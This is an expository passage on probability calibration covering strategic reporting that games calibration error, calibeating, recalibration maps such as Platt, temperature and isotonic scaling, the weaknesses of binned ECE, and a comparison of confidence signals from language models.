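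The honest report does worse here partly because 0.2 is a new value. If the forecaster's earlier reports of 0.2 already had a gap of one case or more, another 0.2 would leave the expected total unchanged. But reporting 0.7 would still lower it by 0.5, the distance between the report and the true probability. If the reports of 0.9 also had a surplus of successes, reporting 0.9 would lower the total by 0.7. Among values with such a surplus, the forecaster gains most by reporting the one furthest above the true probability.

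### Coin flips followed by certainties

Dawid remarked in 1982 that forecasters might "cheat" to a limited extent by quoting probabilities they did not believe. In some sequences, cheating can remove calibration error completely. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* with three equal blocks of events. The first block is fair coin flips, no event in the second happens, and every event in the third happens. The forecaster knows this in advance.

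With 100 events in each block, a truthful forecaster reports 0.5 for the flips, then 0, then 1. It makes no error on the last 200 events, but the number of heads differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so its expected ECE over the 300 events is about 4/300, or 0.013.

A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the flips. If 54 come up heads, it reports 0.5 for eight events in the second block, which it knows will not happen. It has then reported 0.5 for 108 events, of which 54 came true. If 46 flips come up heads, it waits for the third block and reports 0.5 for eight events that are certain to happen, which again gives 54 out of 108. All its other reports are truthful. Each block is long enough to offset even 100 heads or 100 tails, so the ECE is always exactly 0. The eight or so false reports raise the expected Brier score from 0.083 to about 0.090.

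Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, use a version with repeating groups of three events: a flip, a certain failure and a certain success. After heads, the forecaster reports 0.5 for the failure, and after tails it reports 0.5 for the success. The record is then perfect at the end of every group, at the price of one false report in each. The Brier score doubles, from 0.083 to 0.167. (Their paper also measures how far other calibration measures reward such behavior and proposes a replacement.)

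Both tricks require the forecaster to see some outcomes before making its remaining reports. Qiao and Valiant point out that a classifier that labels a whole batch of cases at once cannot hide its errors this way. It can still lower its ECE by merging groups, as B does.

### Calibeating

An expert who used forecast-hedging would be calibrated but would have to ignore everything they knew about the weather. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether a forecaster could gain calibration without losing expertise. Their method, "calibeating", does this by correcting an expert's reports as outcomes come in.

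Suppose again that it rains every second day, and that an expert says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones. The expert separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly but is underconfident, so the ECE is 0.25 and the Brier score is 0.0625. Changing the forecasts to 100% and 0% would bring both scores to zero. Saying 50% every day would also bring the ECE to zero, but it would raise the Brier score to 0.25. Minimizing calibration error alone therefore does not favor the first change over the second.

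Foster and Hart's target therefore includes the refinement score, which is the average variance of the outcomes within each group of equal reports. It equals the Brier score minus the squared calibration error (the reliability term), and it is 0 for this expert and 0.25 for the constant forecast. One forecaster calibeats another if, in the long run, its Brier score is no higher than the other's refinement score. Its Brier score is then lower than the other's by at least the other's squared calibration error.

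In hindsight this is easy, because you can replace each forecast with the frequency observed in its group. Foster and Hart's rule does almost as well in real time. It replaces each of the expert's forecasts with the frequency of the event in earlier cases that had the same forecast. In the example, after one day of each kind, it turns every 75% into 100% and every 25% into 0%.

The rule uses a group's average so far instead of its final average, which adds at most 1/i to the total squared error on the i-th case in the group. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically. So if the expert uses k different reports over t cases, then for any sequence of weather outcomes, the rule's Brier score exceeds the expert's refinement score by at most k(ln t + 1)/t.

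Applied to C, the overconfident forecaster in the running example, the rule would have an expected Brier score of about 0.172 over the 1,000 questions, compared with 0.176 for C and 0.170 for A. The worst-case guarantee takes longer to become useful because, with two reports, the bound falls below C's squared calibration error of 0.00625 only after about 2,900 questions.

B's reports put all the questions in one group, so the rule cannot help B and would only return the success rate so far. The rule also fails if the expert never repeats a report, because there are then no earlier cases to look up.

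The corrected forecasts are not necessarily calibrated. Foster and Hart also give a randomized procedure that calibeats the expert and is calibrated. One way to do this is to run a separate copy of forecast-hedging for each distinct value the expert reports. Every copy is calibrated on its own cases, so the combined record is too. The copies can split the expert's groups further, which never worsens refinement. If two copies give the same forecast, the event frequencies in their cases are nearly equal, so merging those cases barely worsens refinement.

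Foster and Hart also prove a version of calibeating for log loss. *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability* (2023) gives a related method that works with any strictly proper score and meets a stronger standard of calibration. In exchange, its accuracy benchmark is the expert's original score, which is easier to match than the expert's score after correction.

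## Recalibration after training, from 1999: what coarse bins discard

Calibeating corrects an expert's reports one at a time, as outcomes come in. In machine learning, developers usually make the correction once. They freeze the trained model, run it on held-out cases with known outcomes, and fit a function, called a recalibration map, that turns each report into a better calibrated one. The cases must be held out because the model can look better calibrated on its training data than it is on new cases.

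Four recalibration methods are widely used. Platt scaling and temperature scaling adjust the predicted probabilities with a smooth function, while histogram binning and isotonic regression sort the predictions into groups and assign every case in a group the same probability. Grouping can discard some of the model's information about individual cases.

### Four recalibration maps

John Platt designed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, which are classifiers that output a score instead of a probability. It fits a logistic regression with the score z as its only input:

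new report = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Platt scaling fits a and b by minimizing log loss on the held-out cases. If the model reports a probability r, z can be its log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)). For the overconfident Forecaster C in the running example, a = 0.865 and b = −0.351 turn 0.95 into 0.9 and 0.60 into 0.5, so with enough data Platt scaling turns C into A.

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in 2017. A neural network classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number T, again chosen by log loss. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes. With only two outcomes, this is Platt scaling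 with b fixed at zero. It can't correct C completely because no finite temperature moves 0.60 to 0.5. The best fit, T ≈ 1.4, gives reports of 0.89 and 0.57 and lowers C's ECE from 0.075 to 0.041.

Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed histogram binning in 2001. The procedure sorts the held-out cases by report, cuts the list into B bins with equal numbers of cases, and finds the fraction of true cases in each bin. Each new case then gets its bin's fraction as its report. Some versions use bins of equal width instead.

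In 2002 the same two researchers applied isotonic regression, which sets the bins from the data. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out cases. Suppose five cases have reports of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcome falls from 1 to 0 between the reports of 0.4 and 0.6, so the algorithm pools those two cases and gives both their average outcome, 0.5. The new reports are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With more cases, the algorithm keeps pooling until no step goes down.

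*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, so that result is not evidence that it will be calibrated on new cases. In the example, a single true case at 0.9 was enough to produce a report of 1. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the reports in order, but is more prone to overfitting than Platt scaling.

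### Relabeling and merging

A map is one-to-one if it never gives two different reports the same new value. Such a map changes each group's reported value but keeps the same cases together, so resolution stays the same. Platt scaling is one-to-one unless its slope a is zero.

A map that uses only the reports cannot raise resolution. Merging reports lowers resolution unless the merged groups have the same true frequency, in which case separating them gave no information about the outcome.

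Unlike resolution, AUROC depends on order. A strictly increasing map preserves it exactly, while a strictly decreasing map would preserve resolution but reverse the ranking. Merging creates ties, which can raise AUROC if the original order was wrong. In the five-case example, it rises from 0.83 to 0.92 because the misordered pair becomes a tie and counts as half right. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves more generally that isotonic regression replaces the classifier's ROC curve, whose area is AUROC, with its convex hull.

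With more than two classes, temperature scaling is one-to-one on the full list of class probabilities, but not necessarily on the top probability, which is the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on one question, and 0.51, 0.49 and almost 0 on another. A temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.46 and 0.505, so the first question now has the lower confidence. The AUROC of the confidences can therefore change, even though every predicted class stays the same.

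### The variance inside a bin

The cost of merging follows from the formula for the expected Brier score. Suppose a bin contains groups with different true frequencies f, whose average over the bin is m, and every case in it gets the same report r. The expected score for a case with frequency f is (r − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaged over the bin, this is

(r − m)² + variance of f within the bin + average of f(1 − f)

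The best choice is r = m, which removes the first term. If each group had kept its own correct label, only the last term would remain. Merging therefore raises the best attainable Brier score by the variance of the true frequencies within each bin, averaged over bins weighted by their share of the cases. For A's reports, this is the 0.04 gap between A and B.

Now suppose the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the map uses B bins of equal width. A quantity spread evenly over an interval of width h has variance h²/12. Each bin has width 1/B, so the loss is

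1/(12B²)

A forecaster who reported every true chance would have a Brier score of 0.167. Using one bin, which means always reporting the base rate, raises that score by 0.083. Using two bins raises it by 0.021, and using ten raises it by only 0.0008. The population ECE is zero in all these cases if the bins are labeled correctly.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) applies the same variance formula to an earlier step, in which the model compresses its input into one report. Recalibration cannot recover the information the model loses in that step.

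### Ten bins when most confidences are above 0.9

Ten equal-width bins work well in the even-spread example because the reports fall in all of them. But if a model is right 95% of the time, nearly all its confidences may fall in the top bin.

Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.91 and the other half 0.99, and each confidence matches the accuracy of its group. Recalibrating with ten equal-width bins puts all the answers in the same bin and assigns them all a confidence of 0.95, which is the model's overall accuracy. The new confidences no longer distinguish the group with a 9% error rate from the group with a 1% error rate, and AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.5.

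This raises the Brier score by only 0.0016, from 0.0459 to 0.0475. A bin of width 0.1 can add at most 0.0025, the largest variance possible in an interval of that width. Log loss rises by about 0.019 nats, or 11%, because it is more sensitive to differences near 1.

Bins with equal numbers of cases would separate these two groups, but they can be very wide where reports are sparse. Suppose 90% of a calibrated model's reports are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, and the other 10% are spread evenly below 0.9. With ten equal-count bins, nine divide up the top range, which tells confident answers apart better than equal-width bins do, but the tenth covers everything from 0 to 0.9. That wide bin brings the Brier loss from binning to 0.0068, about eight times the loss from ten equal-width bins.

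### How many bins

More bins never reduce resolution, but they leave fewer held-out cases for estimating each bin's frequency. With n cases in B bins, the map has only about n/B cases for each estimate. The expected squared error of a frequency estimated from k cases is m(1 − m)/k, so adding bins increases the error.

Both costs are in Brier units, so they can be added. For true chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 1,000 held-out cases, they are:

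| Bins | Lost resolution | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0003 | 0.0836 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0004 | 0.0212 |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0009 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |
| 50 | <0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0084 |

The estimation error is the reliability term the recalibrated forecaster will have on new cases. Someone choosing the number of bins by calibration alone would therefore choose one, whereas someone using the Brier score would choose ten. The estimation error is roughly B/(6n), and its sum with 1/(12B²) is smallest when B³ = n, so a million held-out cases would justify about 100 bins.

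Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, approach the choice through a worst-case guarantee. They prove that with probability at least 1 − α, every bin's report is within ε of its true frequency, where

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(n/B − 1)) )

with n/B rounded down. The guarantee assumes only that the held-out and future cases are independent draws from the same source, and that reports don't repeat (a small random adjustment removes the second condition). Allowing a 10% chance of failure, they suggest 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, with gaps of at most 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. The cube-root rule would give 10, 17 and 27. Their numbers are lower because every bin has to be accurate at once, whatever the distribution. With only 150 cases they consider a single bin, which keeps the gap to about 0.1 but,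 they write, "completely destroys sharpness". They call their way of balancing sharpness against calibration subjective.

They also show that one can safely use the same cases to set the bin edges and estimate the frequencies. On credit card default data with ten bins, bringing 90% of reports within 0.1 of the true frequency then took 500 cases instead of 1,000.

### Fitting a curve before binning

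Platt scaling avoids much of the estimation error because it uses all the held-out cases to fit only two numbers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) compares how many cases each method needs to reach a calibration error of ε, measured as the root mean square gap. Histogram binning with B bins needs a number proportional to B/ε², while scaling needs a number proportional to 1/ε² if some curve in its family fits well.

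The drawback of scaling is that its output takes a continuous range of values, so a finite number of bins can't reliably measure the calibration error that remains. Kumar and colleagues therefore combine the two methods in what they call the scaling-binning calibrator:

1. Fit a smooth curve g, such as Platt's, to the held-out cases.
2. Choose B bins that contain equal numbers of the fitted values.
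3. Replace each fitted value with the average fitted value in its bin.

Histogram binning would average the outcomes in step 3 instead. Outcomes are 0 or 1, so the average of 25 of them near a frequency of 0.6 has a typical error of about 0.1. If the fitted values in that bin all lie between 0.60 and 0.61, their average can't be off by more than 0.01. Averaging fitted values lowers the required number of cases to the order of B + 1/ε². With B = 100 bins and a target error of ε = 2%, ignoring constants and logarithms, histogram binning needs 250,000 cases and scaling-binning needs 2,600.

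Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,000 recalibration cases and 100 bins. Scaling-binning had 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and nearly five times lower on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With calibration error limited to 2% on CIFAR-10, scaling-binning also had a 9% lower mean squared error, because it could use more bins. But when they recalibrated only the top prediction on CIFAR-10, histogram binning did better below about 30 bins.

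The final binning step still loses some resolution. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with roughly equal counts in each bin, binning raises the Brier score by at most order 1/B. The increase in the even-spread example, 1/(12B²), is much smaller because every bin there is narrow.

Scaling methods can also stay miscalibrated, however many cases there are, if no curve in their family fits the distortion. Gupta and Ramdas point out that every one-to-one scaling method has a useless calibration guarantee on some data distributions. Histogram binning needs more data but makes no assumption about the shape of the distortion.

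### When binning improves the Brier score

Binning lowers the Brier score when

old reliability term > lost resolution + estimation error

Putting all of C's reports in one bin fails this test, because it removes a reliability term of 0.006 but loses 0.04 of resolution. Binning can pass the test when the forecaster is more overconfident. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.99 for the easy questions, where the true chance is 90%, and 0.97 for the hard ones, where the true chance is 50%. The reliability term is 0.1145 and the Brier score is 0.2845. Ten equal-width bins put both reports in the top bin and replace them with 0.7, which lowers the Brier score to 0.21.

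This is a large improvement, but it makes the forecaster identical to B. Platt scaling could have mapped 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.97 to 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.17. A better Brier score after binning therefore doesn't show that binning was harmless. Showing that requires a comparison with a map that keeps the reports distinct.

### Measured effects

Guo and colleagues compared the maps by ECE. For one network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, histogram binning to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Because the binning methods recalibrated each class separately, they also tended to change the predicted class, which hurt accuracy.

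*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of these maps so far, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. It ranks them by improvement in Brier score rather than by ECE, partly because a map that always returned the base rate would do well on ECE. Since recalibration cannot raise resolution, a lower Brier score means that calibration improved by more than any loss of resolution.

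Smooth maps beat binning in these experiments. For two-outcome problems, the best were Platt scaling on log-odds and two similar methods, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. On the older tabular models, binning methods ranked well by ECE but made the Brier score worse than no recalibration. Isotonic regression did worse than a variant that connects its steps with sloping lines. Even the best maps improved the tabular models only a little, but recalibration consistently improved image classifiers. The benchmark does not include language models.

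*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) measured log loss, Brier score and AUROC for 21 classifiers on two-outcome tabular problems. On average, beta calibration lowered log loss by 13.7% and the Brier score by 3.9%. Venn–Abers prediction, which combines two isotonic fits for each new case, lowered them by 14.2% and 4.1%. Platt scaling lowered log loss by 9.8% on average but improved it in only about half the runs. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% but slightly raised log loss, probably because it can produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and the log loss penalty for a wrong prediction has no upper limit.

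AUROC changed by less than 1% on average under every map, rising slightly with beta calibration and falling with the others. Part of this change can't come from the maps, because Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves AUROC unchanged. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the recalibration cases out of the training data, so the recalibrated models had also learned from fewer examples. The smaller training set may also help explain why some of the strongest classifiers had better log loss without recalibration.

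One of the 21 classifiers always predicted the base rate. Before any recalibration, it ranked first on a calibration measure related to ECE, with an average rank of 3.2, ahead of every model that used the data for each case. By log loss, it tended to beat only a few of the weakest models.

Smooth maps are not always the best choice for recalibration. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested recalibration on five models that predict which telephone customers will leave, and isotonic regression was best for four of them. Temperature scaling failed because the training method had pushed the reported probabilities toward both ends of the scale, and a single temperature could not correct this. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports that adding an intercept, as Platt scaling does, noticeably improved on temperature scaling for tabular data.

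### Maps with more information

The limit on resolution applies only to maps whose only input is the model's report. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, set a separate temperature for each case from the gap between its two largest logits. When they trained this map on log loss for an image classifier, log loss fell by 15% between rounds 30 and 80 of training while ECE rose by 8%. They treat this as a flaw in log loss and train on a smoothed calibration error instead. But a map with extra information can also gain resolution, and if the gain is large enough, log loss falls even though calibration gets somewhat worse.

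*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) trains a small classifier to predict whether a language model's answer is right. Its inputs are existing uncertainty scores and the model's record on the most similar questions in a labeled set. The classifier consistently outperformed the original scores. A method like this could help even Forecaster B, whose stated confidence is always 0.7, because a record of mistakes on similar questions can show that a question is hard.

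## Expected calibration error for neural networks, from 2015

Developers need to measure calibration to decide whether a network needs recalibration and whether recalibration worked. Most use binned expected calibration error (ECE), which *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) calls the most common measure of miscalibration. There are good reasons to measure calibration separately from accuracy, but a map that discards all of a network's information about individual cases can score better on ECE than every real recalibration method.

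### From yes-or-no predictions to deep networks

*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) compared recalibration methods for yes-or-no predictions. The researchers sorted the predictions into ten bins and calculated ECE and the largest gap in any bin, called maximum calibration error. Alongside these, their tables gave accuracy and AUROC as measures of discrimination, and the square root of the Brier score, which they counted as a calibration measure although it also reflects discrimination.

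In one of the simulated tests, a support vector machine had an accuracy of 99% and an AUROC that rounded to 1.00, but an ECE of 0.14. It separated the two classes almost perfectly and still gave poor probabilities, which accuracy and AUROC could not have revealed.

Guo and colleagues brought ECE to a much larger audience in 2017. They used it as their main measure, with 15 bins. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, LeNet got 45% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%. The ResNet got 28% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5% because its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Across their other networks and datasets, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

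Deeper and wider networks tended to have a higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its log loss, which training minimizes, by becoming more confident. On new images, that extra confidence increases the loss from each mistake. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the test images got worse. Log loss is strictly proper, but that guarantee applies to expected loss on new cases, and a large network can lower its loss on the training images without lowering it on new ones.

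Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, credits this paper with setting off intense interest in calibration. Researchers have since proposed about ten new measures a year, and Lane counts 82. The finding about overconfidence has held up less well than the measure. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer image models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that a network's architecture mattered more than its size.

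### Why measure calibration separately?

The ResNet had a lower log loss than LeNet (1.50 versus 1.66) because its better accuracy outweighed its worse calibration. That may be the right overall ranking, but log loss alone, like a Brier score, does not reveal miscalibration. Temperature scaling lowered the ResNet's log loss from 1.50 to 1.04 and LeNet's by less than 0.01. These reductions roughly indicate how much miscalibration contributed to each original figure.

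*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) argues that developers need a single number that measures only calibration, because networks trained on proper scores often still produce uncalibrated probabilities.

This matters most when people or software use the probabilities without adjusting them. Guo and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector has low confidence. Suppose, as another example, that a hospital accepts a network's diagnosis whenever the confidence is at least 0.9, and adds up the stated chances of error to predict how many accepted diagnoses will be wrong. If the population ECE is 0.02, then for 1,000 patients this prediction will be off by at most 20 on average. The same limit holds for any threshold, because the total gap among accepted cases cannot exceed the total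 among all cases.

A calibrated constant forecast has the same guarantee, but the hospital couldn't use it to choose which patients to send to a doctor.

ECE also depends partly on accuracy. A network that assigns 100% confidence to every prediction has an ECE equal to its error rate, so a very accurate network can have a low ECE while being as overconfident as possible. The two datasets on which Guo and colleagues measured an ECE below 1% also had the lowest error rates, 2% and 3%.

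### Only the most likely class counts

A yes-or-no forecast needs only one probability, but a network with 100 classes produces 100 probabilities for each image. Guo and colleagues kept only the largest, the network's confidence, and checked how often the corresponding class was correct. Lane describes this as the most common form of calibration.

The other 99 probabilities have no effect on this version of ECE. Nixon and colleagues point out that a doctor may care a great deal about the second or third most likely disease.

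ECE also pools the classes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) describes a patient whom a network has diagnosed with disease D at a confidence of 0.6. A low ECE means only that, among all patients diagnosed with any disease at that confidence, about 60% have the disease the network named. Suppose the network diagnoses half of those patients with D and is right 40% of the time, and diagnoses the other half with E and is right 80% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is zero, but its confidence in every diagnosis of D is 20 points too high.

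Nixon and colleagues found that this pooling can change which recalibration method looks best. Histogram binning cut the ECE of an ImageNet classifier by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they calculated the error separately for each class, it fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Fitting the bins separately for each class lowered the per-class error to 0.156 but raised the ordinary ECE to 0.083, which is worse than without recalibration.

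### Replacing every confidence with the average accuracy

ECE can improve while a classifier gets many more answers wrong. In Guo and colleagues' results for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, histogram binning lowered ECE from 5.5% to 4.4% but raised the error rate from 22% to 48%. Reporting accuracy beside ECE shows this, and also shows the failure of a classifier that ignores the image and assigns each class a probability equal to its overall frequency. On CIFAR-100, where all classes are equally common, such a classifier would have an ECE of zero but be right only 1% of the time.

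In February 2026, *JUCAL* spelled out a substitution that brings ECE to zero without changing the predicted classes, so accuracy does not reveal it. As described earlier, it gives every predicted class the network's average accuracy, a, as its probability. The other classes share the remaining 1 − a, and each must get less than a. This is possible whenever the network does better than chance. With K classes and equal shares, each other class gets (1 − a)/(K − 1), which is less than a exactly when a is greater than 1/K. *JUCAL* calls the result "absurd".

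A developer can do this without knowing the accuracy on the test set by estimating it from held-out cases, as for any other recalibration map. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 5,000 held-out images and 10,000 test images. If the 110-layer ResNet had the same expected accuracy on both sets, chance differences between them would leave an average ECE of about 0.6%.

| 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 | Error rate | ECE | Log loss |
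|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.50 |
| Temperature scaling | 27.8% | 1.3% | 1.04 |
| Average accuracy for every image | 27.8% | about 0.6% | 1.87 |

Guo and colleagues tried six recalibration methods on this network, and temperature scaling had the lowest ECE. The substitution would halve that ECE and leave accuracy unchanged, so a comparison based on accuracy and ECE would rank it first. Log loss would rank it below the original, overconfident network, and the AUROC of the confidences would drop to 0.5.

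ECE can also rank methods differently from other measures when nobody is trying to exploit it. The *JUCAL* experiments tested ways of calibrating an ensemble, a group of networks whose probabilities are averaged. One method, which adjusts the temperature of each network before averaging, came second overall on the other measures, including log loss and the Brier score, but was among the worst on ECE. *JUCAL* still treats a very high ECE as a sign that a model's probabilities are inaccurate. This is reasonable, because neither the substitution nor anything like it can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated.

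### Errors in the estimate

Binned ECE only estimates population ECE, and the estimate can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the reports. For example, the earlier forecaster reports 0.701 for the easy questions and 0.699 for the hard ones. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.7, so they separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.199. Fifteen bins have boundaries at 0.667 and 0.733, so both groups fall in the same bin and the ECE is zero. If the forecaster raises both reports by 0.002, the ten-bin ECE drops from 0.199 to 0.002.

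Real networks are rarely this sensitive to one boundary, but the choice of bins still matters. Nixon and colleagues note that most confidences are close to 1, so one or two bins often determine most of the ECE. They also ranked ten networks by many versions of calibration error, which differed in how they set the bins, which probabilities they included and whether they squared the gaps. A rank correlation of 1 means that two versions put the networks in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Depending on the type of measure, the average correlation was between 0.43 and 0.62 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.11 and 0.35 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They recommend bins with equal numbers of cases, which gave more stable rankings as the number of bins changed.

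Wide bins can make ECE too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Suppose a network reports 0.91 for half its answers and 0.99 for the other half, but the first half are right 99% of the time and the second half 91%. Every report is off by 0.08, and the network is more confident in the answers that are more often wrong. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. With unlimited data, binned ECE can never be higher than the true ECE, because grouping answers can cancel errors but can't add to them. For the same reason, splitting a bin never lowers the binned ECE.

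Combining datasets can have the same effect. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centers, measures calibration separately for each held-out group of images and then averages the results. Pooling groups with different cancer rates would let overestimates in one group cancel underestimates in another.

Small samples make ECE too high, because it counts chance differences as error even when a network is perfectly calibrated. For a bin with k cases and a true frequency of m, the expected gap is about 0.8√(m(1 − m)/k). If the reports are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, then sorting n cases into B bins gives

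expected ECE ≈ 0.31√(B/n)

With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.04 on 1,000 cases and about 0.01 on 10,000, purely by chance. Using 100 bins for 1,000 cases would reduce cancellation within bins but raise that forecaster's ECE to about 0.10. Lane therefore suggests asking how often a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE at least as high as the observed one, which researchers can estimate by simulating new outcomes from the model's reported probabilities.

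These faults are separate from ECE's failure to be proper. Errors cancel inside a bin when the evaluator combines reports that the forecaster kept apart, so narrower bins and more data will reveal them. No choice of bins can separate the cases that Forecaster B combined, so B's ECE would be zero even if it were estimated perfectly. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a study of models that predict the activity of chemical compounds, makes the same distinction when it describes calibration errors as improper scores that leave out refinement.

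### Three confidence signals from the same language models

In October 2026, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of finding out how confident a language model is. They used five small Qwen2.5 models and six sets of factual and mathematical questions, which made 30 combinations of model and question set. The three signals were:

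- **Verbal:** the model chooses one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers convert it to a number.
- **Internal:** a simple classifier reads the model's internal state before it answers and predicts whether repeated answers would agree.
- **Behavioral:** the model answers ten times, and the signal is how far those answers agree.

Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the signals separately for each combination. They had predicted that the behavioral signal would be the best calibrated and the verbal signal the worst. Instead, the ECEs were 0.036 for verbal (interval 0.024–0.061), 0.037 for internal (0.031–0.058) and 0.043 for behavioral (0.035–0.061). The difference between the best and the worst was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so the data did not support any ranking.

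However, these figures come from different sets of questions, because many questions lacked one or more of the signals. For a fair comparison, Ghosh and colleagues also looked at the 842 test questions that had all three:

| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Behavioral | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

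On the same questions, ECE ranks the signals in the opposite order from resolution and the Brier score. The behavioral signal has twice the resolution of the verbal one and almost twice the ECE. Someone choosing by ECE would pick the signal that is worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The verbal signal resembles Forecaster B. The models were right on 28% of the matched questions, and in nine of the ten combinations that supplied those questions, the recalibrated verbal confidence never went above 0.5. The models' stated confidence varied little even before recalibration. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. Recalibrating a signal that hardly varies gives something close to the base rate.

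Sorting 842 questions into ten bins adds about 0.002 by chance to both the reliability and resolution terms, which is too little to explain the gap between resolutions of 0.032 and 0.064. The verbal signal's reliability term was only 0.0017, so that signal may be perfectly calibrated. The behavioral signal's was 0.008, which indicates real miscalibration.

The exact ratio of two is less reliable. Ghosh and colleagues give no interval for it, and the matched questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations, all with models from one family. Recalibrating each combination separately also adds information to every signal about which question sets are hard, so part of the measured resolution comes from telling question sets apart. The behavioral signal also takes about ten times as much computation, because the model has to answer ten times.

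### Simulated predictors with known probabilities

A simulation avoids these uncertainties because the true probabilities are known. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They drew each question's chance of a right answer evenly from between 0 and 1, then compared several predictors, including these three:

| Confidence in each answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
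|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The question's true chance of a right answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 or 0 at random, with 1 as likely as a right answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

ECE ranks the predictor that always reports 0.5 slightly above the one that reports the true probability for every question. The second predictor's ECE of 0.01 can only be estimation error, since true probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

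AUROC would not be a safe replacement for ECE. The random predictor has a higher AUROC than the constant one because it outputs 1 more often on easy questions. But its predictions are always fully certain and a third of them are wrong, and its Brier score is worse than the constant predictor's.

Even the second predictor gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, whether they are right or wrong. Xia and colleagues therefore propose further tests, including one that checks whether a model's confidence changes when the meaning of its answer changes.

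## Differentiable calibration penalties, from 2018

Recalibration repairs a network's confidence after training. Since 2018, researchers have also tried to prevent miscalibration during training, by adding a calibration penalty to the loss that the network minimizes:

training loss = log loss + λ × calibration penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The training objective must still include log loss, because a network can achieve a low penalty without learning to classify anything.

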